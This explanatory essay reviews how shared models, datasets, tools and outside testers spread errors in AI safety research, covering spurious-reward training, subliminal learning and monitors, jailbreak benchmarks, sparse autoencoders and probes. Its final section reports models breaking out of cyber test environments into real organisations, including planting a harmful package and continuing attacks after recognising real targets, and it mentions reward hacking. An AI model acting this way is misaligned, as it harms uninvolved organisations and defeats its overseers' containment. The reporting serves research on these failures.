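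The model scored 49.4% before training. Rewarding correct answers raised this by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding each answer at random with a 50% chance raised it by 21.4. Even rewarding any answer put in the required box raised it by 13.8 points.

Shao and colleagues then trained eight more models with the same rewards, including general-purpose Qwen models, Llama models and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. The table covers the eight models for which they also tested a prompt that made each answer start with "Let's solve this using Python."

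| Model | Score before training | Answers containing code | Score when made to start with Python | Effect of rewarding wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 65% | 64.4% | +24.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 54% | 60.4% | large gain |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 92% | 22.2% | clear gain |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | 0% | 13.0% | clear gain |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 0% | 15.2% | little or no gain |
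| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 36.8% | 0% | 8.2% | little or no gain |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 0% | 7.8% | little or no gain |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | 98% | 18.6% | flat or worse |

Someone who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore conclude that the reward teaches mathematics, even though a random reward would have done nearly as well. Shao and colleagues cite ten recent papers that drew their conclusions mainly from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so this was a real risk. They retested two published methods, one that rewards the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not improve the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the methods, because Shao and colleagues kept the original training settings, and for the second method the original training example, instead of searching for ones that suited each new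 model.

The table suggests that the gains came largely from changes in whether the models used code. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code while working on a problem, although it couldn't run the code and had to guess the output. It was right on 60.9% of the problems where it did this and 28.0% of the rest. Training with any of the weak or random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or higher. Averaged across rewards, problems on which the model switched from words to code accounted for 58.3% of its improvement. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, however, was less accurate with code than without, and 93.9% of its gain came from problems on which it stopped using code.

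It is still odd that a random reward could strengthen any habit. GRPO, the training algorithm in these experiments, samples 16 answers to each question and gives each one an advantage relative to the group:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, and r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If rewards are random, A averages zero for every answer, so training should not favor any answer. But GRPO also has a clipping rule, which discourages any update from changing a word's probability by more than 20%. Shao and colleagues show that under random rewards, the rule's only effect on average is to pull back probabilities that move outside the permitted range. For a word with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the rule never pulls that word down. For a word with probability 0.02, the downward pull starts at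 0.024. Likely words therefore tend to become likelier, and the model does more of what it already did. Without clipping, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, although some runs improved by chance.

### Had the model already seen the answers?

Wu and colleagues proposed that Qwen had memorized the test problems. They gave each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

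Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems at random, so that no model could have seen them, and repeated the training. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. They conclude that these results rule out mathematical strength as the explanation and point to contamination, meaning that test problems had leaked into the training data.

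The evidence for leakage is strong, but the arithmetic test is less decisive than Wu and colleagues suggest. A habit that helps a model solve competition problems may not help it work through long sums. They also used a different reward for the arithmetic, which gave partial credit for near misses. Shao and colleagues' results are mixed evidence for contamination. On questions from the 2024 AIME, a high-school competition, random and wrong-answer rewards each added 10.2 points. On the 2025 questions, which came after the models' training data, rewards other than the correct one changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, as we would expect from contamination. Yet the model stayed accurate on familiar problems with changed numbers, which it could not have done by recalling stored answers.

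The two accounts are partly compatible. Wu and colleagues accept the clipping argument and apply it to memorised answers, which also have high probabilities. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that random rewards shift the model towards retrieving memorised answers. Shao and colleagues called clipping a conjecture in the first version of their paper, but by the February 2026 revision they were giving it as their explanation.

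Other researchers have since questioned both accounts. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes a third explanation based on the model's general strength. Supporters of this explanation argue that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal, and they report gains on models other than Qwen. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to the baselines in this literature. They argue that a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat the same model's score under ordinary prompting with a few worked examples. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that small differences in prompt format can considerably change the starting scores of Qwen's mathematics models. Part of a reported gain may therefore come from the model learning to follow the format.

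*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) isolates the role of the model more cleanly by comparing two versions of one OLMo model. The first had been trained on 3,896 billion tokens (pieces of text), and the second on 5 billion more, an increase of about 0.1%, drawn from a new stage of training. Although both then learned from exactly the same stored answers and random rewards, the extra training was enough to change the result. Even when a study covers several model families, its findings may therefore depend on which version of each model it used.

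*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unresolved, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. For safety research, the cause matters less than the size of the potential mistake. A team might train a small open model to be more honest and measure the result on a public benchmark. If almost any training raises that model's score, a useless method will look effective to every team that uses the model.

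Controls can also protect against this error. Shao and colleagues found it on Qwen itself by adding a random reward as a control, and they recommend such controls alongside tests on models with different pretraining. A field that used only one model could have caught the error the same way and with less compute, since each of their training runs took about a day on eight high-end chips. But a control on Qwen cannot show whether a real effect in Qwen also exists in other models. This matters for safety problems such as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer did not intend. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers primed the model to do it, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A group that used only one of the two families would have got the wrong impression of the other.

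### Traits that pass between related models

A shared base model can also create a hidden connection between models that researchers treat as separate. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) called one such effect subliminal learning. In one experiment, they told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They kept only the correctly formatted numbers and trained a "student" model on them. The student sometimes came to prefer cats too, although cats appeared nowhere in its training data. This happened when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but generally not when they came from different ones.

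Nief and colleagues describe a hypothesis that would explain this. Inside a given model, raising the probability of one word, such as "owl", may also raise that of unrelated words or numbers, such as "087". A teacher model that is more likely to say "owl" would then produce "087" slightly more often, and training a student to do the same would also make it more likely to say "owl". A student built on a different base model would lack that particular link.

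This could matter for monitors, the models that watch other AI systems for bad behavior. If a lab trains a monitor on text from the system it will watch, and the two share a base model, the monitor might acquire some of that system's traits. Filtering the text would not help, because the traits would leave no visible signs in it. Similarly, if several research groups train Qwen models on data from another Qwen model, their models could all inherit one trait, and the groups could report it as several findings. A monitor that reads the text without training on it would not acquire traits this way, but it could still share the watched model's blind spots. These are inferences from experiments on student models, not monitors.

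The effect is also less dependable than the first results suggested. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. They traced much of the variation to LoRA, a cheap way of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ frozen and trains only a small addition:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B and A are the new matrices, r is their rank, which limits how complex the addition can be, and α scales it. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instruction a model receives before a conversation. An untrained Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. At the best rank, a student trained on numbers from a wolf-favoring teacher mentioned them 50.4% of the time when the system prompt matched the one in training, and 12.9% of the time with no system prompt.

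Shared settings mattered as much as the shared model. Cloud and colleagues used LoRA rank 8 for their open model and found the effect for only four animals. Nief and colleagues found it for several more at higher ranks, including eagles, for which it barely appeared at rank 8. If everyone had copied the original setting, the field would have kept underestimating how many preferences can pass this way. Researchers who used only LoRA and never trained all the weights would make the opposite error and overestimate how general the effect is.

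Two further studies tested more models, but their results are inconclusive. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the original approach produced a meaningful effect in only one of four models, and it failed for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found the effect in Pythia-160M, a very small base model from another family, but the effect's strength varied widely with the teacher's training settings.

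### One set of harmful requests

Datasets spread much as models do. In 2023, Zou and colleagues released AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests that researchers use to test whether a model refuses. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) still treated it as an established benchmark.

AdvBench has at least two known defects. *TwinBreak* (2025), a study of jailbreaks, points out that some of the 520 requests closely resemble each other, so the dataset contains fewer than 520 separate tests. *Behind the Mask* (2025) notes that the requests also tend to state their harmful purpose directly, and it offers an alternative that hides the purpose inside ordinary-looking technical design tasks. A model that has learned to react to alarming words could do well on AdvBench and still help with a disguised request. Every group that relied on AdvBench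 would then overrate the model in the same way.

Testing several versions of each request doesn't remove the overlap. The 2026 study applied six jailbreak techniques to each of AdvBench's 520 requests, which gave it 3,120 test cases. If the results for the six versions of a request have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for effective signals gives 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7 independent cases per request, or about 890 in total, and fewer once the similar requests are taken into account.

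Later datasets were meant to fix these problems. According to *TwinBreak*, HarmBench improved the quality of AdvBench's requests and removed redundant ones, leaving 200. JailbreakBench pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on a similar topic, to show whether a model is refusing just because of words such as "kill". StrongREJECT has 313 requests and avoids the repetition and unanswerable questions of earlier sets. But 55 of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests come from HarmBench, which began as a revision of AdvBench, so a result that holds on all three has passed fewer independent tests than it appears to have.

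These defects are a good reason to expect errors in earlier findings, but it's unclear which conclusions would change without them, or by how much. A clean comparison would rerun the same attacks on the same models, with the same judge, and change only the requests. Published research doesn't seem to include such a comparison for AdvBench.

### Safety findings tested on several families

Some safety findings from a single model also hold in others. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, also makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Turner and colleagues (2025), cited by Nief and colleagues, reproduced this across several model families, sizes and training methods, which makes it much less likely to be a quirk of one company's model.

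Until recently, many jailbreak studies could report results for only one or two models. Some newer studies are designed to check whether their findings hold across more models. *TukaBench* (2026), which tests jailbreaks in African languages, evaluates thirteen open and closed models to see whether safety patterns hold across developers and successive generations of a model family.

Testing several model families also makes researchers less likely to miss an effect. Llama 3.1 models showed little benefit from random rewards, resisted reward hacking and did not show subliminal learning. If researchers had used Llama 3.1 as their only open model, they might have dismissed all three effects as quirks of other models, or not found them. No family is a safe default, because a model that lacks one problem may have another that nobody has looked for.

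Testing a result on a second model from the same family is a weaker check than testing it on one from a different family. Shao and colleagues found that models within a family generally responded alike, which they attribute to similar pretraining data. They chose OLMo partly because its training data are public. When an OLMo model behaves differently from a Qwen model, researchers can search OLMo's data for the reason, but not Qwen's.

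## What happened when interpretability research converged on sparse autoencoders?

Research tools can spread through a field as widely as base models do. From 2023, much of interpretability research concentrated on one tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Labs released trained SAEs, other groups built on them, and most papers used the same few scores to evaluate them. In 2025 researchers reported that SAEs did worse than a much simpler method on practical tasks, and by 2026 others had found faults in the scores. The episode gives some evidence of how long a shared mistake can last and who corrects it.

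### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. The numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because each tends to respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the model has more concepts to represent than numbers, so it stores each concept as a direction, a particular pattern across many numbers. An SAE is meant to recover those directions.

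Suppose x is the list of n activations for one token at one layer. An encoder turns x into a longer list z with m entries, called latents, almost all of which are zero:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The SAE learns the weights W_enc and b_enc, and σ is a function that sets weak or negative values to zero. A decoder then rebuilds the original activations from z alone:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one learned direction. Apart from the constant b_dec, the reconstruction x̂ is therefore a sum of a few directions, each multiplied by the strength of its latent. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise a loss, averaged over many tokens:

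L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes two common alternatives. TopK SAEs keep only the K largest latents for each token. JumpReLU SAEs set a latent to zero if it falls below a learned threshold, and their loss penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

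Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can have a very large number of latents. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations from Gemma-2-2B, or 32 latents for each dimension of the activations. In many of their tests, only about 160 latents were active at a time.

Researchers interpret a latent by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common, usually by asking another language model. Early SAEs had latents that responded to Arabic text or to citations in scientific papers. But the training loss does not measure whether a latent is meaningful. Researchers hoped that the concepts a model actually uses would be the most economical way to reconstruct its activations, and they had no list of those concepts to check this against.

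### How it became the default

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, trace sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to work on images from 2011 onwards, in which they learned features such as edges. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, and separately Cunningham and colleagues, used them to find interpretable latents in small language models. In 2024, Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI to GPT-4. Anthropic also found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in its answers.

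Others joined in quickly. The 2024 posts in a forum's index on *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* include a commentary on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet results, a more efficient way to train SAEs, and a study of whether SAEs transfer between versions of a model. Training SAEs for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, so many groups used SAEs that someone else had trained. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and another group released Llama Scope.

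Common tools grew up around these releases. The SAELens library loads a published SAE in a few lines of code, as the instructions for Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* show. On the Neuronpedia website, anyone can type in a sentence and see which latents respond. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) scores hundreds of open-source SAEs on a standard set of tests. Newcomers learned on the same SAEs too. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that ARENA, a training programme for safety researchers, had used the 2024 release in its teaching material. For someone entering the field, another SAE project was probably the easiest one to start.

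The groups also evaluated their work in similar ways. Papers that proposed a new SAE design usually reported how accurately it reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence that SAEs helped with practical tasks. They cited three studies in which SAEs had helped, each examining a single example, and knew of only two in which SAEs had failed. More than a year after the method became popular, hardly anyone had published a careful comparison with the alternatives.

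### Simpler probes did better

The main alternative was the linear probe. To train one, researchers record a model's activations on labelled examples and fit one weight per activation, so that the weighted sum separates one class from the other. An SAE probe does the same with a small number of latents. Researchers expected linear probes to do better on examples like those in the training data, since an SAE loses some information when it rebuilds the activations. They thought SAE probes might do better on unfamiliar examples, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

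In a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by training probes to detect when a user is asking for help with something harmful, even if a jailbreak disguises the request. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. On the test prompts, the linear probe scored a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one about 99.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

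The best single SAE latent did worse than the linear probe. Probes that used five or more latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but generalized less well to unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that the original SAEs had seen too little chat, so they trained them further on real chat responses. This helped, but the linear probe still did better.

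The choice of prompts may have made this test easier than it looks. Some of the unfamiliar harmful prompts came from AdvBench, whose requests are openly harmful. The new jailbreaks were a real change, but the requests underneath them may still have been easy to recognise. This may partly explain why the linear probe was almost perfect, and subtler requests might have changed the size of the gap.

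Kantamneni and colleagues ran a broader comparison on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They chose four difficult conditions in which they expected SAEs to help:

- very little training data, down to two examples
- lopsided classes, with as few as 5% of examples in one of them
- wrong labels on up to half of the training examples
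- test examples that differed from the training data, for instance in language

Trying many SAE probes and keeping the one with the best test result makes SAEs look better than they are. For the first two conditions, Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method that did best on validation data and only then scored it on separate test data. They did this once with five ordinary methods and once with SAE probes added. In the other two conditions the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard kind of linear probe.

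SAE probes gave no consistent advantage in any of the four conditions. With plentiful, balanced data, the imaginary user picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and did slightly worse overall than without the option of using one.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels report that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger method to compare against. For example, SAE probes that used latents from only the last token of a text beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of tasks. That share rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use latents from every token, but when an ordinary probe could also use every token, the share fell to 8.7%. Newer SAE designs rebuilt activations more accurately but did not perform significantly better on these tasks, in the statistical sense.

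Smith and colleagues decided to put less work into SAEs, citing their own probing result, Kantamneni and colleagues' study, and other groups' failures to use SAEs to erase knowledge from a model or steer its behavior. They speculated that the interpretability community had "over invested" in SAEs. The team turned to other topics, including comparing two models and interpreting models deliberately built to deceive.

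The team still found a use for SAEs. One latent that separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts turned out to contain questions. They removed accidental clues like this from the data before comparing the methods, which presumably also helped the linear probe. The published gap between the methods therefore understates what the SAEs contributed.

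### Faults in the shared scores

These results were puzzling because SAEs had been doing well on their own tests. Korznikov and colleagues investigated this using artificial activations for which they knew the right answer. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each example by adding about 20 of them. They gave the SAEs the correct number of latents and level of sparsity. In the more realistic version, some directions appeared thousands of times as often as others.

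All four SAE designs tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which many researchers would have considered a decent reconstruction. But three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

The loss makes this outcome likely because a rare direction adds little to the average error, so learning it barely lowers the loss. With the frequencies in this test, the most common 8% of directions make up about 55% of all appearances. An SAE that learns only those can account for more than half of the variation.

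But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because three of the four designs also failed in a simpler test where every direction was equally common. They recovered almost none of the directions (3 out of 3,200 for one design), although they still accounted for about 67% of the variation. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the failure is not a property of all SAEs. Both tests used artificial activations in which each direction appeared independently of the rest, unlike in real activations. Korznikov and colleagues expect more realistic data to make the task harder.

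The true features of real models are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues tested how well an SAE would score on these models if it could barely learn. They initialized each decoder direction at random and kept it close to that starting point during training. The restricted SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability of latents, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts inside a model. In an SAE with tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance.

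These restricted SAEs were only partly random, though. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Within that limit, a direction could still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept unrelated to its starting point. Two random directions in a model of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the restricted SAEs could still learn a good deal.

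Korznikov and colleagues also ran a stricter version with completely fixed directions, and some of the scores fell. The fact-editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62 for one SAE design, and the share of variation reconstructed fell from 0.85 to 0.58 for another. The probing score, however, stayed at 0.70 in one comparison. A good probing score is therefore very weak evidence that an SAE has learned real concepts, while the fact-editing test is somewhat more informative. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how the field evaluates SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

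*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited SAEBench and found that two of its scores failed badly. Both involve deleting latents. One measures whether this removes a bias from a classifier, and the other measures whether it disrupts the intended classifier while leaving related ones alone. In some settings, both scores got worse as an SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

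Chanin also trained four similar SAE designs from three random starting points each. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several of the others, a different design scored best from each starting point. A new design's higher score in a single test could therefore easily have been due to luck.

Together, the two studies suggest that SAE designers have few reliable measures to guide them. Reconstruction scores are precise, but an SAE can score well on them while missing most of the true concepts, and most of the other scores are too noisy to rank similar designs. Zhang and Wang (2026) add in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that the usual interpretability score weights every latent equally, although a few latents account for a large share of the activation. In some SAEs, ten latents carried over 30% of the total activation on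 an input. The most dominant latents also tended to be less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, which an unweighted average hides.

The most reliable score in Chanin's audit was added to SAEBench after the benchmark was published. It is built on 113 tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues' study, one of those that disappointed the field, whereas the original SAEBench version used five datasets.

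### Were the tests fair to SAEs?

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results all concern known concepts. To train a probe for harmful intent, researchers first have to choose that concept and label examples of it. The probe will then usually beat an SAE because it has access to the full activations, while the SAE has discarded some information. On this view, SAEs are more useful when researchers don't know which concept to look for and so can't train a probe for it. Examples include finding out what makes people click on some headlines more than others, or what a model represents after it has written the first line of a poem.

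This distinction fits the published results well, but SAEs have competitors at discovery too. Kantamneni and colleagues could find the same faults in their datasets with ordinary probes, although the SAE tools made it considerably easier. In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, Marks, an interpretability researcher, mentioned an exercise in which teams audited a model and plain semantic search proved a good alternative to SAEs. Anyone who defends SAEs as discovery tools therefore needs to compare them with other methods, the kind of comparison that was missing for probing.

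Marks also objected to the test itself, arguing that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might lose to a linear probe. He therefore thought the result counted against interpretability in general for this task, not against SAEs in particular. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels' post suggested two reasons why such an SAE might lose. The model might represent some concepts at a layer other than the one the study used for every task, and other concepts might combine more simple features than the SAE probes could use. Smith and colleagues admitted that they had also become less sure that an ideal SAE should win.

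Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, replied that a tool has to be useful on tasks people care about, and that if SAEs were a major advance, clear successes should be easier to find. The objection and the reply address different questions. Marks gives a good reason not to infer that SAEs have found the wrong concepts from their worse results on probing tasks. But a lab that wants to detect harmful requests cheaply still has good reason to use the linear probe.

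The defenders disagree about what SAEs are for. Marks attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems nobody had anticipated. He saw more value in cases where researchers know what they want to remove or monitor but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, Marks and colleagues had used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender when guessing people's professions, without labelled examples of gender. He acknowledged, however, that deleting gendered words also worked well, which made the success less impressive. One of the two benchmark scores that later failed Chanin's audit was based on the SAE method.

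Labs still use SAEs in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's safety tests, lists SAE features among the practical tools in its alignment assessment. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes how researchers find conversations in which a model behaves worryingly and look for the latents that are active in them. Some of these latents suggest that the model suspects it is being tested. The researchers can then monitor other conversations for the same latents. They call SAEs valuable for this but also "unwieldy", since even a short conversation can activate thousands of latents, many of them about grammar.

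As a remedy, they propose training an SAE on the average of all the activations in a conversation turn. An AI judge preferred the resulting description of a turn to the ordinary one 77% of the time. But the averaged latents were worse for identifying which of ten turns they came from, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary latents. These are a lab's informal reports about its own tools, and they do not establish that a simpler method would have missed the same behavior.

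### How long the correction took, and who made it

About a year and a half passed between the first sparse autoencoder results on language models in 2023 and the negative findings of early 2025. The audit of the benchmark came more than a year after that. Shared scores probably caused part of the delay, because researchers could keep improving reconstruction without checking whether anything else improved. But the comparison that changed minds used linear probes, which were already common, so any group could have run it earlier. Nobody can say how much sooner a more varied field would have run it.

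Shared tools also made the correction easier once people tried. Kantamneni and colleagues took their SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope instead of training their own. Chanin could check the scores behind many papers by auditing one benchmark. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs with an open-source library, and each took about 12 hours on a single chip. If every group had used private SAEs and scores, a critic would have had to refute each group's results separately, and each group could have answered that its version was different.

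The same sharing makes the critics' results less independent of one another than they look.

| Study | Language models | SAEs | Authors' earlier work on SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, chat version | Gemma Scope, plus retrained versions | seven of eight had helped build Gemma Scope |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope | two of five had helped build Gemma Scope |
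| Korznikov and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3 8B | their own | all six had proposed an SAE design |
| Chanin | mainly Gemma 2 2B | Gemma Scope and his own | had co-written studies of SAE defects |

The studies by Smith and colleagues and by Kantamneni and colleagues share two authors. Both focus mainly on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and use SAEs from the same release, Gemma Scope, so an unusual flaw in that release would have affected both. The Llama results make it less likely that such a flaw explains the findings, because those SAEs came from another group and used the TopK design, which did best in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test. Smith and colleagues also mention that Apollo Research, an independent safety organisation, had found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes.

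The critics were mostly insiders. Kantamneni and Engels did their work in a mentoring programme under Nanda, who had helped build Gemma Scope, and they wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win". People who had built SAEs knew how to give them a fair trial, for example by retraining them on chat data, and their conclusions were more credible because they had a stake in the opposite result. No funder had to bring in outsiders to produce these findings, which counts against the fourth premise of the argument for diversifying, that shared errors would not fall as far without a deliberate push.

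The insiders still needed a rival method. If everyone had stopped using linear probes, there would have been no practical baseline for judging a reconstruction score of 0.85. The episode is therefore better evidence for maintaining older methods than for recruiting different people. The error was also easier to expose because the weights were public and the test data was labelled. The documented harm was misdirected research, not a wrong decision to release a model. A shared error about whether a frontier model is deceiving its developers would be much harder to expose, because nobody has labels showing when the model is being deceptive.

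The correction may have spread too uniformly as well. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Garriga-Alonso writes that people now tell him SAEs don't work and imply that he should study something else, which he considers an overcorrection. If many researchers dropped SAEs because one prominent team had, their agreement would add little evidence beyond that team's opinion. The team itself had made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, but in December 2025 it still released Gemma Scope 2, a larger collection of SAEs for the newer Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) hoped that outside researchers would use it to audit AI agents and to work on problems such as jailbreaks.

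## What happened when several labs relied on the same outside tester?

Labs can share outside testers as well as models and tools, and one tester's mistake can then affect every lab that uses it. This happened in 2026, when Irregular, a small Israeli company that runs cybersecurity tests, mistakenly left some of its test environments connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organisations. This was a failure to contain the models, which is a different problem from several labs misjudging how dangerous their models are.

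### Who tests whose models

Few organisations have the skills to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's coverage, names METR, a nonprofit, and Apollo Research besides Irregular. Government institutes do similar work. OpenAI works with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, which has red-teamed its safeguards against biological misuse. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the UK institute had also checked Gemini 2.5. METR has evaluated models for Anthropic, OpenAI and other labs for years, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR accepts no payment, but the labs give it free access to their models.

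Labs often name their outside testers in a model's system card, but each card covers one lab's model, so readers have to piece together who else a tester works for. The counts below are minimums because testers do not always name their clients.

| Tester | Type | Labs | Minimum count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | company | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI | 4 |
| UK AI Security Institute | government | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | 3 |
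| METR | nonprofit | Anthropic, OpenAI, others not named | 2 |
| CAISI | government | OpenAI | 1 |

Anthropic and OpenAI therefore share at least three outside testers. Much of the outside scrutiny of their models comes from the same few testers, though neither lab depends on a single one for everything.

Outside testers sometimes review a lab's tests instead of running their own. When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it invited outside assessors to review its methods and results because repeating the work would have taken too many resources. Such a review can catch bad reasoning, but the reviewer sees mostly evidence the lab collected.

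Testers and labs also share software. The UK institute's Inspect is a free framework that gives a model tasks, then records and scores what the model does. Anthropic's Petri, also free, uses one AI model to draw another into simulated situations and a third to score the transcripts. Petri runs on Inspect, so a scoring bug in Inspect could affect users of both, but the code is public and any user can look for the bug. It is unclear how many labs rely on either tool, and the published explanations of the 2026 incidents attribute them to the setup of Irregular's environments, not to these tools.

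### How the tests reached real organisations

Irregular has about 35 employees. It builds simulated computer networks for capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information (the flag). Labs usually switch off a model's cyber safeguards for these tests to measure what it can do without them. The test environment then has to keep the model away from real systems.

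That barrier was sometimes missing in Irregular's environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines it used were online. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

The earliest known case dates from January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Three more Claude models did similar things from April onwards. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 put a harmful software package in a public code library. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used what it obtained to enter a security company's systems. An internal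 research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an unrelated company, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

OpenAI (2026) reports another name clash, in which its model exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target. Meta's model breached an outside company. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. The Chinese news report *谷歌承认Gemini在安全测试中自主入侵三家企业* (虎嗅网, 2026) adds that Gemini stopped each time after recognising that the company was real.

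None of this came to light until OpenAI disclosed a separate incident on 21 July. During one of OpenAI's own tests, its models had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching its past cybersecurity tests for anything similar. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have got online and found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Four of the six runs had hit the same organisation. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

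In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that the first search had missed. These contained the January incident and brought the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, from cybersecurity tests and much else, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this wider scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

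### Who told whom, and when

The published accounts disagree on how the news spread. Constantin (2026) writes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular told the four labs in late July. But Anthropic says it found the incidents itself on 23 and 24 July and told Irregular on 27 July. Antena 3 reports that Irregular, in a statement to CNBC, credited Anthropic with raising the problem first, which supports Anthropic's version. Irregular then told OpenAI on 29 July. It also told Meta and Google, but neither has given an exact date.

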